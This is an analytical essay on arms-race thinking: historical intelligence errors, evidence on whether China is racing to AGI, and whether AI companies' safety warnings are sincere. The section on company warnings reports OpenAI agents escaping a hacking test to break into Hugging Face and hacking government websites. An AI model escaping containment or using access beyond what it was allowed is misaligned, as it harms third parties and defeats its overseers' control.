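Haydn Belfield wrote about the German bomb and the missile gap because he worried that people concerned about AI would make the same mistake. In both cases, brilliant and well-meaning experts became convinced they were racing a totalitarian enemy. They called for a "sprint", by which Belfield means a project that takes the same share of national output as the Manhattan Project did. That share was 0.4%, or about $84 billion a year for the United States when he was writing. The enemy was not sprinting, and the main effect of the race was to produce dangerous weapons sooner. Belfield thinks it may have brought the atomic bomb forward by a decade and ICBMs by about five years, though nobody can check such figures.

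Belfield fears that AI experts will one day believe in an "AGI gap", a real chance that a hostile rival will build AGI first, and will demand a sprint of their own. He finds the atmosphere at RAND in the 1950s uncomfortably familiar. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks there among colleagues who thought they were saving the world, and he didn't join the generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect. Belfield has heard people in AI say the same about pensions. The resemblance shows that clever, dedicated people can share an illusion, but it isn't evidence that a particular fear is wrong, since people facing a real emergency would also work long hours.

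He advises experts to be highly confident that a rival has started a sprint before they support one, and to look for evidence such as government spending, the use of computing power, and leading researchers who stop publishing. He also advises them to be wary of secrecy, which kept Rotblat's reasons from his colleagues and the 1961 missile estimate from the public. Finally, he says they should not give up their power easily, because neither sprint could have succeeded without them.

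Several readers objected. One thought Belfield was judging the scientists with hindsight, because a Nazi monopoly on atomic bombs would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of it justified the Manhattan Project. If failing to prepare for a real German bomb would have been nine times as bad as building an American one needlessly, the project was worth starting if the chance of a German bomb was above 10%. In 1941 it was easy to believe the chance was that high. Belfield largely agreed, and had already written in his essay that the scientists were arguably right to begin. The objection is a much weaker defence of what happened after the Strasbourg papers, when the chance of a German bomb was surely far below 10%.

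It also weakens his first piece of advice. If the stakes are high enough, a government can't always wait until it is highly confident about its rival. But a sprint towards AGI may itself be dangerous. That would make a needless sprint more harmful, so a government would need a higher probability that its rival is sprinting to justify doing the same.

Another reader denied that the scientists had given up their power, arguing that they had used it very effectively while acting on a false belief. Belfield replied that he was thinking partly of their failure to leave when they learned the truth. This is the best-supported lesson of his two cases, because in both the Americans discovered their mistake and carried on. The version of the argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is more cautious and accepts that not every sprint is a mistake.

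### Why famous cases give no base rate

A third reader complained that Belfield had chosen two cases that supported his view and mentioned the others only briefly. In one of those, American intelligence had expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets succeeded in 1949. Belfield conceded that two cases could not show which error was more common, but he had meant them as a memorable warning.

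Famous cases make governments' suspicions look wrong more often than they were, and adding three more doesn't solve the problem. Writers remember suspicions that led to a war or a needless arms race, but soon forget those that proved correct and led to sensible precautions. Suppose governments form 100 suspicions about secret programmes, and 60 are right. If 10 of the 40 mistakes become famous but only 2 of the 60 successes do, then 83% of the famous suspicions (10 of 12) are wrong, compared with 40% of all suspicions. Secrets that nobody has discovered are also missing from the historical record.

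The five cases are not independent either. The United States features in all of them, and the error about Iraq in 2002 was partly a reaction to the error of 1990. The cases are also hard to score, because Germany did have a nuclear programme, though a modest one, and the Soviet Union did eventually build hundreds of ICBMs.

The cases are more useful for showing how the truth comes out, and how late.

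| Case | What revealed the truth | Time from assumption to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| German bomb | Occupation, which yielded papers, ore and scientists | About 5 years |
| Missile gap | Satellites, spies and intercepted messages | About 4 years |
| Team B | Nothing conclusive about Soviet aims | – |
| Iraq | Occupation and a nationwide search | 1 to 2 years |
| Biopreparat | A defector, then inspections and an official admission | About 17 years |

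Satellites were good at finding missile sites, which are large and hard to disguise. Occupying a country gives the fullest view of its secrets, but the occupation of Iraq came only after a war that suspicion of hidden weapons had helped to justify. United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles by the time they left the following March. To anyone who already presumed that Iraq was hiding its weapons, the failure to find them was weak evidence that they did not exist.

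In each case, people's assumptions affected which evidence they gathered and how they interpreted it. The Manhattan Project's leaders were so worried about revealing their own work that they did not tell their intelligence officers what to look for. Soviet leaders expected Americans to cheat, so Nixon's decision did not reassure them. Scientists who trusted the Soviet Union attributed the outbreak in Sverdlovsk to food poisoning.

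Governments' suspicion of their rivals helped bring on the nuclear arms race and a war in Iraq that killed many thousands of people. But trusting a rival also allowed a banned weapons programme to grow for most of two decades. American analysts made both mistakes about Iraq within twelve years. They missed a real nuclear programme in 1990, resolved not to be fooled again, and in 2002 reported one that did not exist.

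## Is China racing to build AGI first?

Some Chinese companies are openly trying to build AGI, but public evidence does not show that the Chinese state is organising a race for it. People who say that China is racing to AGI may mean any of four things:

- Chinese companies want to build AGI.
- China's leaders want it.
- The state is organising an effort to build it before the United States does.
- The state is doing so in secret.

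Writers often support a later claim on this list with evidence for an earlier one. But a founder's ambitions are weak evidence of what the Communist Party's leaders have decided. Those leaders can also want the world's best AI industry without starting a crash programme for AGI. Only the last claim requires secrecy, although the leaders could also want AGI more than they admit.

### What Chinese companies want

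Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, whose cheap models surprised its American rivals in early 2025. In July 2026, a transcript of his four-hour meeting with investors that May circulated online. According to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, he told them long-term work on AGI came before maximising profit. In remarks collected in elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), he said he hoped DeepSeek's next model would help develop its successors, an approach he called the fastest way to AGI.

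Yao (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, found no public recording to support the transcript and no confirmation from DeepSeek, but noted that a Chinese newspaper had checked it with the company's institutional investors. Founders who want money have a reason to exaggerate, but Liang had already said in 2024, when DeepSeek was still turning outside investors away, that its destination was AGI.

*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the heads of Zhipu and Alibaba have also said they want AGI, and that Zhipu hopes its next model will be "fully self-training". So the first claim is true, and the companies are open about this goal.

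These companies may want AGI for different reasons than American believers in a race expect. The fear of losing the race depends on the idea that AGI will soon lead to superintelligence and a decisive strategic advantage. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. A company that expects AGI to be only a very capable worker has less reason to fear coming second. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* observes that Liang does not sound like someone racing against time and that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours. Liang also prefers to keep some distance from the state, though he sees value in supporting Chinese chipmakers.

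### What the leadership asks for

The AI+ Initiative, the government's main plan for AI, is about putting AI to work in factories, hospitals and other parts of the economy. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. According to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the goal is to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. China has urgent reasons for this, including a shrinking, ageing population and weak domestic demand.

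The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AGI, but says only that China will "explore development paths" for it. The usual Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI", which suggests broad usefulness more than superhuman power. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment as saying that the party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now.

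China's leaders are nonetheless very ambitious about AI. TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026) reports that in January 2026 President Xi Jinping called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and urged a "whole-of-nation" approach. That September, a senior official described AI as the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). Both remarks are about AI in general, so a government that cared mostly about robots, chips and exports could also have made them.

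On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. According to jacquesthibs, some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view. The essay does not call for slowing AI development.

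The essay is some evidence that people near the top of the party take very powerful AI seriously. They would have to do so before organising a race to build it, but the essay is little evidence that they have organised one. A leadership that thought AGI was close would be more likely to allow such an essay, but one rushing to build AGI might prefer not to advertise that AGI could kill everyone, and these two effects roughly cancel out.

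### The case that the state is organising a race

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) recounts. Chatham House, a British think tank, has described AGI or superintelligence as the "key goal" of competition between the two countries, because the winner would gain an advantage its rival could not match. The commission's recommendation concerns U.S. policy, so it is not evidence of what China is doing.

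State funding is better evidence. Economists estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, and the government and state banks promised hundreds of billions more in 2025, according to enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, which summarises a New York Times report. On a visit to a technology park near Beijing in February 2026, Xi praised China's ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings. China is also building data centres very quickly. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026) reports that China has 24 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 56 in the United States, and that China has about 50 more under construction or announced.

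A state would spend this much whether it was racing to AGI or wanted a strong AI industry. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes support spread across chips, start-ups, robotics, health care and local pilot zones, whereas the Manhattan Project concentrated money and people on one goal. Private investors in the United States put about $285 billion into AI in 2025, more than the Chinese funds' estimated total for 24 years. Xi has also warned provincial governments against reckless spending on AI, after earlier projects left computers idle.

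A better test is whether the state is gathering its scarce chips in one place, as it does in mid-2026 in *AI 2027*. On 6 November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published an estimate for Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the site's capacity at 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts it at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip.

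Those two figures imply that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of nearly 1.2 million H100s. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* estimates that all of China has 2.5 to 2.8 million. To match the American site, China would have to put more than 40% of its AI computing power in one place. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could easily pool their chips while competing so fiercely.

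American export controls would keep Horinger fairly small whether or not China was racing. But the site has only about 3% of China's total, and a government determined to reach AGI first could have given one project much more. RAND reports that China is building a national network to pool computing power across public and private data centres, which would help an AGI project but would also help thousands of ordinary companies rent capacity. The Horinger estimate is therefore modest evidence against an organised race.

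### The "dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, calls the story of a race for decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his argument at length. He says a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but the strong version of this story comes almost entirely from the West. In his account, the real race to AGI is between mostly American companies, and many people who warn about China stand to gain from investments or looser rules.

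In 2025 he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, published the essay *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* in The Wire China. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and that its top leaders had not made AGI a national target. They also saw no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-type project.

Transformer's 2026 investigation of how the story spread in Washington, based largely on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, traces American fears to 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2025,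 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke still saw no sign of such a project.

Companies have used the argument for many purposes. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 opponents of a California bill on safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

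This history shows that the story was useful to the people who told it, but not that it was false. Transformer accepts that some believers are sincere. It also discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which paid for some of the think tanks and policy fellowships that the investigation describes. Readers who dismissed the race story because of who paid for it would have to dismiss the investigation for the same reason. The evidence about China's plans and spending is a better reason to doubt the story than the motives of those who promote it.

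That evidence also predates the new Five-Year Plan, the "main battleground" remark and the *Qiushi* essay. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke described a government that cared mainly about economic development. Its plans still fit that description, but its advisers may have become more convinced that AGI is near.

### What Chinese censors did with *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes Chinese spies, a race with America and a Chinese AI that betrays the party, so it offered an unusual chance to look for signs of what the Chinese government thinks about AGI. In April 2025 a group of researchers examined nine Chinese articles, discussions and videos about it, most from the first few days after publication. They proposed that censorship could show how seriously the government took AGI.

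The researchers named three signs that would suggest AGI had become a national security priority in China. Censors would block foreign forecasts about AGI more consistently, people inside China would discuss AI in more uniform terms, and officials would issue approved messages about China's abilities and ambitions. If forecasts like *AI 2027* kept circulating freely, AGI might not yet be such a priority. Unlike Earl Warren, the researchers said in advance what each result would suggest.

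People in China could open the *AI 2027* website without special software. But an article on two large news sites, Sina Finance and The Paper, gave the scenario's timeline with every reference to China removed. A video of an interview with two of the scenario's writers ended before the discussion of a race with China. Some bloggers did retell that part of the plot, including one who presented it as science fiction. A discussion on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, drew about 155,000 views, and many commenters objected to China's role as the villain.

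This is very weak evidence about the government's aims. Chinese censors care most about material that could bring crowds together, and most of the posts had small audiences (one had 24 views). The cuts could have come from an official, an editor or a nervous writer, and a nervous writer would leave out a plot against the party whether or not China was racing. A government with a secret AGI project might also leave the website alone to avoid drawing attention to the project.

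The survey is more useful as a baseline for later ones, but the researchers would need to define the third sign more precisely. By late 2026 China had issued plenty of official messages about AI, including Xi's speech to the World AI Conference in July and the *Qiushi* essay. These stressed open models, human control and danger, all of which a government that was not racing could easily have stressed too.

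### Could the race be secret?

The table compares three possibilities: no state race, a race the government announces, and a race it hides. The percentages are rough judgments of how likely each observation would be in each case.

| Observation | No state race | Open race | Secret race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI+ plan does not mention AGI | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| The state invests heavily in AI | 80% | 95% | 95% |
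| Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the largest American site | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| *Qiushi* warns that AI could threaten human survival | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| The government is preparing a general AI law | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Xi publicly supports open models | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| Censors leave the *AI 2027* website alone | 90% | 60% | 80% |

The row about legislation matters because a government in a hurry would be less willing to burden its companies. The Wire China essay reports that the government has been working on an AI law since mid-2023, and PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry promised in September 2026 to further improve laws and safeguards. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Sheehan recalls that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote their first rules for chatbots.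 But most of the tests that China now requires are about political content, and a racing government would still want chatbots that do not criticise the party.

Anyone can download open models, including Americans, so a government that wanted a decisive lead would have good reason to stop its best laboratories from releasing them. But ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* describes how Xi spoke in favor of open source in July. China could still run a secret project separately from the companies that publish their models.

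Suppose an analyst starts with an 80% chance of no state race, 10% of an open race, and 10% of a secret one. If the seven observations were independent, they would lower the chance of an open race to about 0.3%, but the chance of a secret race only to about 9%. This is because public plans and speeches can nearly rule out a race that the government would announce, but not one that it would hide. The observations overlap, so the true changes should be smaller.

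A secret project would still leave physical traces. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that American intelligence track data centres' power use, chip smuggling and China's most important researchers. It also warns that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress before.

Outsiders can find a large site quite easily. Huawei had announced the Horinger site, but Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that Epoch estimated its power from satellite images. Analysts counted and measured the cooling units, calculated how much heat they could remove, and checked the result against the site's electrical substation and backup generators. The images cannot show what the computers are working on.

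Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 is about eight times the capacity of Horinger and roughly a third of China's total. A hidden project could use such chips, but so could companies. In the leaked transcript, Liang says DeepSeek can get some "noncompliant chips", and it wants them for models it publishes. Smuggling is therefore weak evidence of a secret state project.

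Better evidence may come when China has a model as capable as Claude Mythos. Zhipu's co-founder has predicted that this will happen by the end of 2026, and an American think tank expects it around February 2027. ChinaTalk describes three ways the government might respond: let companies release such models freely, restrict them to trusted organisations as Anthropic did, or nationalise the companies. Nationalisation would be much more likely if the state wanted to run an AGI project, though the government might also nationalise the companies because it feared cyberattacks.

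### How the belief could make itself true

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if enough Americans believe it is. Neither government has to be aggressive for this to happen, because precautions against a race can look like racing.

Suppose each government thinks there is a 20% chance that the other has organised a race to AGI, and would start its own crash programme if that figure passed 40%. As a precaution, the United States stops selling China its best chips. China responds by spending heavily on chips of its own. American analysts think there is a 90% chance that China would do this if it were racing, and a 30% chance if it were not. Their estimate of the chance that China is racing therefore rises from 20% to 43%, and the United States begins a crash programme. China now faces a real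 race and joins it, although neither country was racing at first.

The American analysts mistakenly ignored the effect of their own government's decision. A country that has just lost its supply of chips would probably make its own even if it had no interest in AGI. If the chance that it would do so is 80% rather than 30%, the analysts should raise their estimate only to 22%, and the race does not start.

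Chip policy has followed the first part of this pattern. Transformer reports that the Biden administration imposed export controls in October 2022 partly out of fear that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. According to Világgazdaság, China now offers lower taxes and cheaper electricity and water to data centres that use Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's. An American who already believes China is racing to build AGI can read these incentives as preparation for that race, but a country might also offer them to protect itself from further controls.

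The language on both sides has hardened too. The Trump administration opened its 2025 AI Action Plan by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. At a meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that when American AI leaders called for slower development in September 2026, China Daily described the appeal as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and the Global Times saw a "Cold War playbook". These are premises about America's hidden intent, and they rest on much the same kind of inference as American claims about China.

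ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a viral post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who fears that AI will soon surpass his work. He wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped. He particularly did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. His post is evidence that rivalry drives people inside the companies, but not that the state has given them orders.

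The evidence fits this pattern only in part. China announced its aim of leading the world in AI five years before the export controls, so American fears did not create that ambition. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing to AGI. It has allowed Nvidia to sell some H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. On 20 November 2026 President Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. China's record of their meeting gives little more detail, so it is too early to tell whether the agreement will change what either government does.

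## Are AI companies' warnings a cover for other aims?

The leaders of the main American AI companies probably believe their own warnings, even though their companies stand to gain from some of the rules they propose. But many people in the public dispute treat any sign of commercial advantage as proof that the warnings are insincere.

### Six days in September

In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Warnings from inside the industry multiplied in September. On the 6th, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Two days later, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said the industry was "gambling with our lives".

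AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* lists what followed that week. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and dropped its opposition to four California bills, and Anthropic published a 154-page report on how people misuse its models. That Friday, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked the leading companies to slow down together, called for regulation of all of them, and proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside their offices. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed within a day.

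The three men are fierce rivals, so their sudden agreement looked suspicious. In *AI Could Be Dangerous*, the former congressman Adam Kinzinger declined to say anyone had staged it but called the sequence of events "convenient". But all three had seen the July break-in and the public reaction to Coxon, which gave them a common reason to act, like Searle's strangers running from the rain.

Someone planned the publicity for Coxon's resignation. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) points out that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story 18 minutes before he posted. But the only person known to have advised him, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a critic of the companies. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who led *AI 2027*, told the Associated Press that he had advised Coxon beforehand. In the same report, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm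 on AI safety*, he accused the companies of using their warnings to "dissipate and redirect" the political will for real limits.

### Promotion, distraction and favourable rules

The Associated Press asked former insiders and analysts what the companies had to gain. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction draws attention away from dangers that already exist, such as military systems that use AI to kill people. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought the companies wanted to look like the safest bet before selling shares to the public, and to build "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors.

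Others see the warnings mainly as advertising. John Thickstun of Cornell University told the Hindustan Times in July that OpenAI had been running the same campaign since it announced its language model GPT-2 in 2019. In his view, the company calls its technology dangerous to suggest that it is powerful and therefore deserves large investments and privileged treatment by regulators. The investor Michael Burry calls the warnings "hype and puffery", according to Goble's *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide* (2026).

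The most common accusation is regulatory capture, which happens when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, said it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture" if the companies insisted on their own framework. The writer Cory Doctorow (2026) argues in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* that the companies fear competition. Townhall adds an economic argument. An audit is a fixed cost, which a large company absorbs more easily than a start-up does. Legal liability, which Amodei's September essay does not mention, grows with what a product does, so it would cost Anthropic more.

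Anthropic replied to the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois pointed out that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* opposes the proposals but confirms Anthropic's reply, noting that Amodei asked a Senate committee for a "testing and auditing regime" in 2023. He also kept giving warnings after the share sale they were supposedly meant to help. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering in history, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. On the 30th, Amodei published a second essay, with five principles for AI legislation, and announced that Anthropic had delayed the next model's training by at least six weeks (Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes the announcement). These dates are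 evidence against the idea that Anthropic invented its demands to sell shares, but not against the idea that it wanted a moat, since it could have wanted one in 2023 and could still want one now.

### The "hoax" that helps China

President Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax" designed to help China. He is claiming both that the danger is not real and that the people who spread the idea want China to gain.

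The claim about people fits the companies badly. OpenAI supports an effort in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. A company that was trying to help China would have little reason to do that. Slower American development might still help China, but the people who propose a policy don't necessarily intend all its effects. Chinese state newspapers took the opposite view, reading the same appeals as a scheme to keep America ahead.

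### Alexander's case against the plot

The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in an October 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten that all the stories about a corporate plot are "clearly false". He reasoned that experts outside the companies are just as concerned, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the plots would be "incredibly dumb".

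His evidence about experts begins with a survey of researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. He describes them as mostly academics with no company affiliation. The survey has run several times, and its results vary with the year and the wording of the question.

| Round | People who answered | Chance of human extinction or a similar disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, several wordings | 2,778 in the whole survey | 38% to 51% of them gave at least 10% |
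| 2023, one question with the wording Alexander quotes | 1,321 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 2024, as Alexander reports it | 1,580 | Over half gave at least 10% |

The range for 2023 comes from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). The figures for the single question appear in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which put an adapted version to an audience at Harvard. A median of 5% means at least half of respondents gave 5% or less, and the mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. Alexander's "over half" is at or above the top of the earlier range, which may reflect growing worry or a different wording.

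Even the lower figures show that the fear is common among people with no AI company to promote. Showing that outsiders are "just as concerned" would require separate results for researchers inside and outside the companies. A survey of the field is also not a good test of whether the fear is justified. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety.

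Alexander also points to individuals. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning with Yann LeCun, both began campaigning about the danger in 2023. Alexander says that neither had ties to a major AI company, though Hinton had worked at Google until that year. LeCun is not worried, and runs an AI company of his own. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. Few people would risk that much money to keep up a pretence, so his warnings are probably sincere, but this does not show whether the executives who stayed are sincere too.

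Townhall doubts that the people raising the alarm are independent. It reports that Coxon once held a scholarship from an Anthropic investor's foundation, and that the first accounts to spread his post belonged to people whose groups receive money through another investor's fund. Sincerity is hard to judge from such ties, because a rich person who truly feared AI would have reason both to fund campaigns about it and to invest in the company that seemed most careful.

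The ties matter more to the question of who should inspect Anthropic. Amodei named METR, a non-profit evaluator. According to The American Conservative, METR says it takes no money from AI companies but gets some from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. A legislator could reasonably want a different inspector without believing that anyone has lied.

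The leaders' early statements are stronger evidence that they did not invent the fear in 2026, because the statements date from 2013 to 2017. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he took part in a long debate about superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told a podcast that he worried about many organisations racing to build AGI and hoped they could cooperate, which is close to what he proposed in 2026. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014.

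But a person can sincerely hold a belief and also make use of it. In 2015 Altman wanted regulation that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and founders tend to see their own companies as good. That June, before OpenAI existed, he predicted that AI would most likely end the world, "but in the meantime there will be great companies". Whether or not he was joking, he expressed both fear and commercial hope. Old statements are also weak evidence of present aims, because aims can change within months, as the notes in *Musk v. Altman* suggest.

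The remaining claim is that warning the public would be a poor way to pursue a hidden aim. The warnings have harmed the industry. Kinzinger traces much of the public anger about data centres to two years of frightening talk from AI companies. In 2025 Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration over AI policy put government contracts worth billions at risk, according to Mint's *The AI CEO fighting Trump over the future of technology*. A company that only wanted favourable rules would have done better to win over the officials who write them.

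Still, companies do adopt bad plans, and informed observers disagree about whether this one is bad. Rolfes, for example, called it "genius". Anthropic's record share sale shows that the warnings did not ruin the company, although it might have raised as much or more without them. Alexander's argument is a reason to doubt that there is a plot, but only for those who agree with him that the plan would be bad for business.

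### Sincere people with useful rules

Several critics agree with Alexander that the companies' warnings are sincere but still criticize the companies. Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, told Tom's Hardware that many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held". But he thinks the companies have a conflict of interest, because they are spending huge sums while cheaper rivals, many of them Chinese, catch up. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) concludes that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". It also quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agrees that Anthropic's staff are truly worried but says that by building AI they make it seem acceptable for anyone to build it.

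These objections concern what the companies' proposals and products would do, so proving that the companies are sincere would not answer them. The objections are also easier to investigate than motives. An economist can estimate what an audit would cost a start-up, and a lawyer can read a bill to see who chooses the auditor, without knowing what Amodei privately wants.

Some details favour the critics. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the federal agency that tests AI models, said that the companies were promising to set their own auditing standards and pick their own evaluators, rather than asking for more oversight by that agency. In October somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *AI #191*, the newsletter writer thezvi described it as similar to a proposal called the FRONTIER Act but weaker, and found Anthropic's first explanations unconvincing. The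 bill's text is consistent both with believing that a strong bill would fail and with wanting credit for supporting regulation without the burden.

AI Central tries to infer the motive from the proposed remedies. The July break-in happened after OpenAI had switched off safety systems for a test, yet the proposed laws would require audits and incident reports, not better containment during tests. AI Central concludes that preventing another such failure is not the laws' main purpose. But an on-site evaluator might well notice that someone had switched off the safety systems, and laws often set general duties and leave the engineering to others.

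Amodei's November principles are harder to explain as an attempt to protect Anthropic from competition. They would let the government stop a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from selling it. Anthropic could keep out small competitors without giving officials the power to stop its own work. But a company risks little by endorsing a principle before Congress is ready to vote, so Anthropic's lobbying on an actual bill will be better evidence of its motives than the essay.

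### When an interest should lower belief

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of who makes it or why. A roofer who says a roof leaks wants to be paid to fix it, but the roof may still leak, and the owner can check the attic. Goble writes, "A real danger and a commercial advantage can coexist."

A company's interest in sounding powerful matters if nobody else can inspect its model. Suppose a listener puts the chance that an unreleased AI model is seriously dangerous at 20%. An independent tester would raise the alarm in 60% of cases if the model were dangerous and in 10% if it were not. The tester's warning is six times as likely if the model is dangerous, so it raises the listener's estimate to 60%. A company that gains by sounding powerful might give a warning in 90% of cases if the model were dangerous and in 60% if it were not. Its warning is only 1.5 times as likely if the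 model is dangerous, so it raises the estimate to about 27%.

If a company would issue a warning whatever it found, the warning is not evidence for or against the danger, and the same is true of a routine denial. Even a sincere warning does not carry full weight, because a company founded by people who fear AI will attract others who fear it, and they may see danger in a model that an outsider would find harmless.

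People don't need to discount evidence that they can check for themselves. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, an interviewer asked Amodei about the criticism that Anthropic's work was "safety theater". He answered that some of its claims "just can be verified now" while others "will depend on the future". Transluce, an outside evaluation group, revealed in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites. People still disagree about what such incidents mean. The security researcher Dan Guido called the July break-in "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", blaming OpenAI's engineering more than the character of its AI. That disagreement is about known events, and OpenAI's reasons for publicising them don't affect who is right.

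The people who dismiss the danger have interests too. Jensen Huang agreed with Trump that there had been too much alarm, and his company, Nvidia, sells chips to the companies that might slow down. Semafor reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed a petition by 1,224 AI workers for regulation to slow development, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued against restricting superintelligence to a few institutions. Meta's open models are among those that strict rules would affect most. LeCun was still Meta's chief AI scientist in November 2025, when he accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture (tportal's *Amodei proziva Big Tech, LeCun optužuje za manipulaciju*). A reader who discounts Amodei's testimony because of his interests should discount theirs too.

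### Our love, their hatred

People seldom apply such discounts evenly. In *Motive Attribution Asymmetry for Love vs. Hate Drives Intractable Conflict* (2014), the psychologists Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges reported five studies of 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. They asked participants how much each side acted out of love for its own group and how much out of hatred for the other. Participants tended to say that their own side acted more out of love than hatred, and that their opponents did the reverse.

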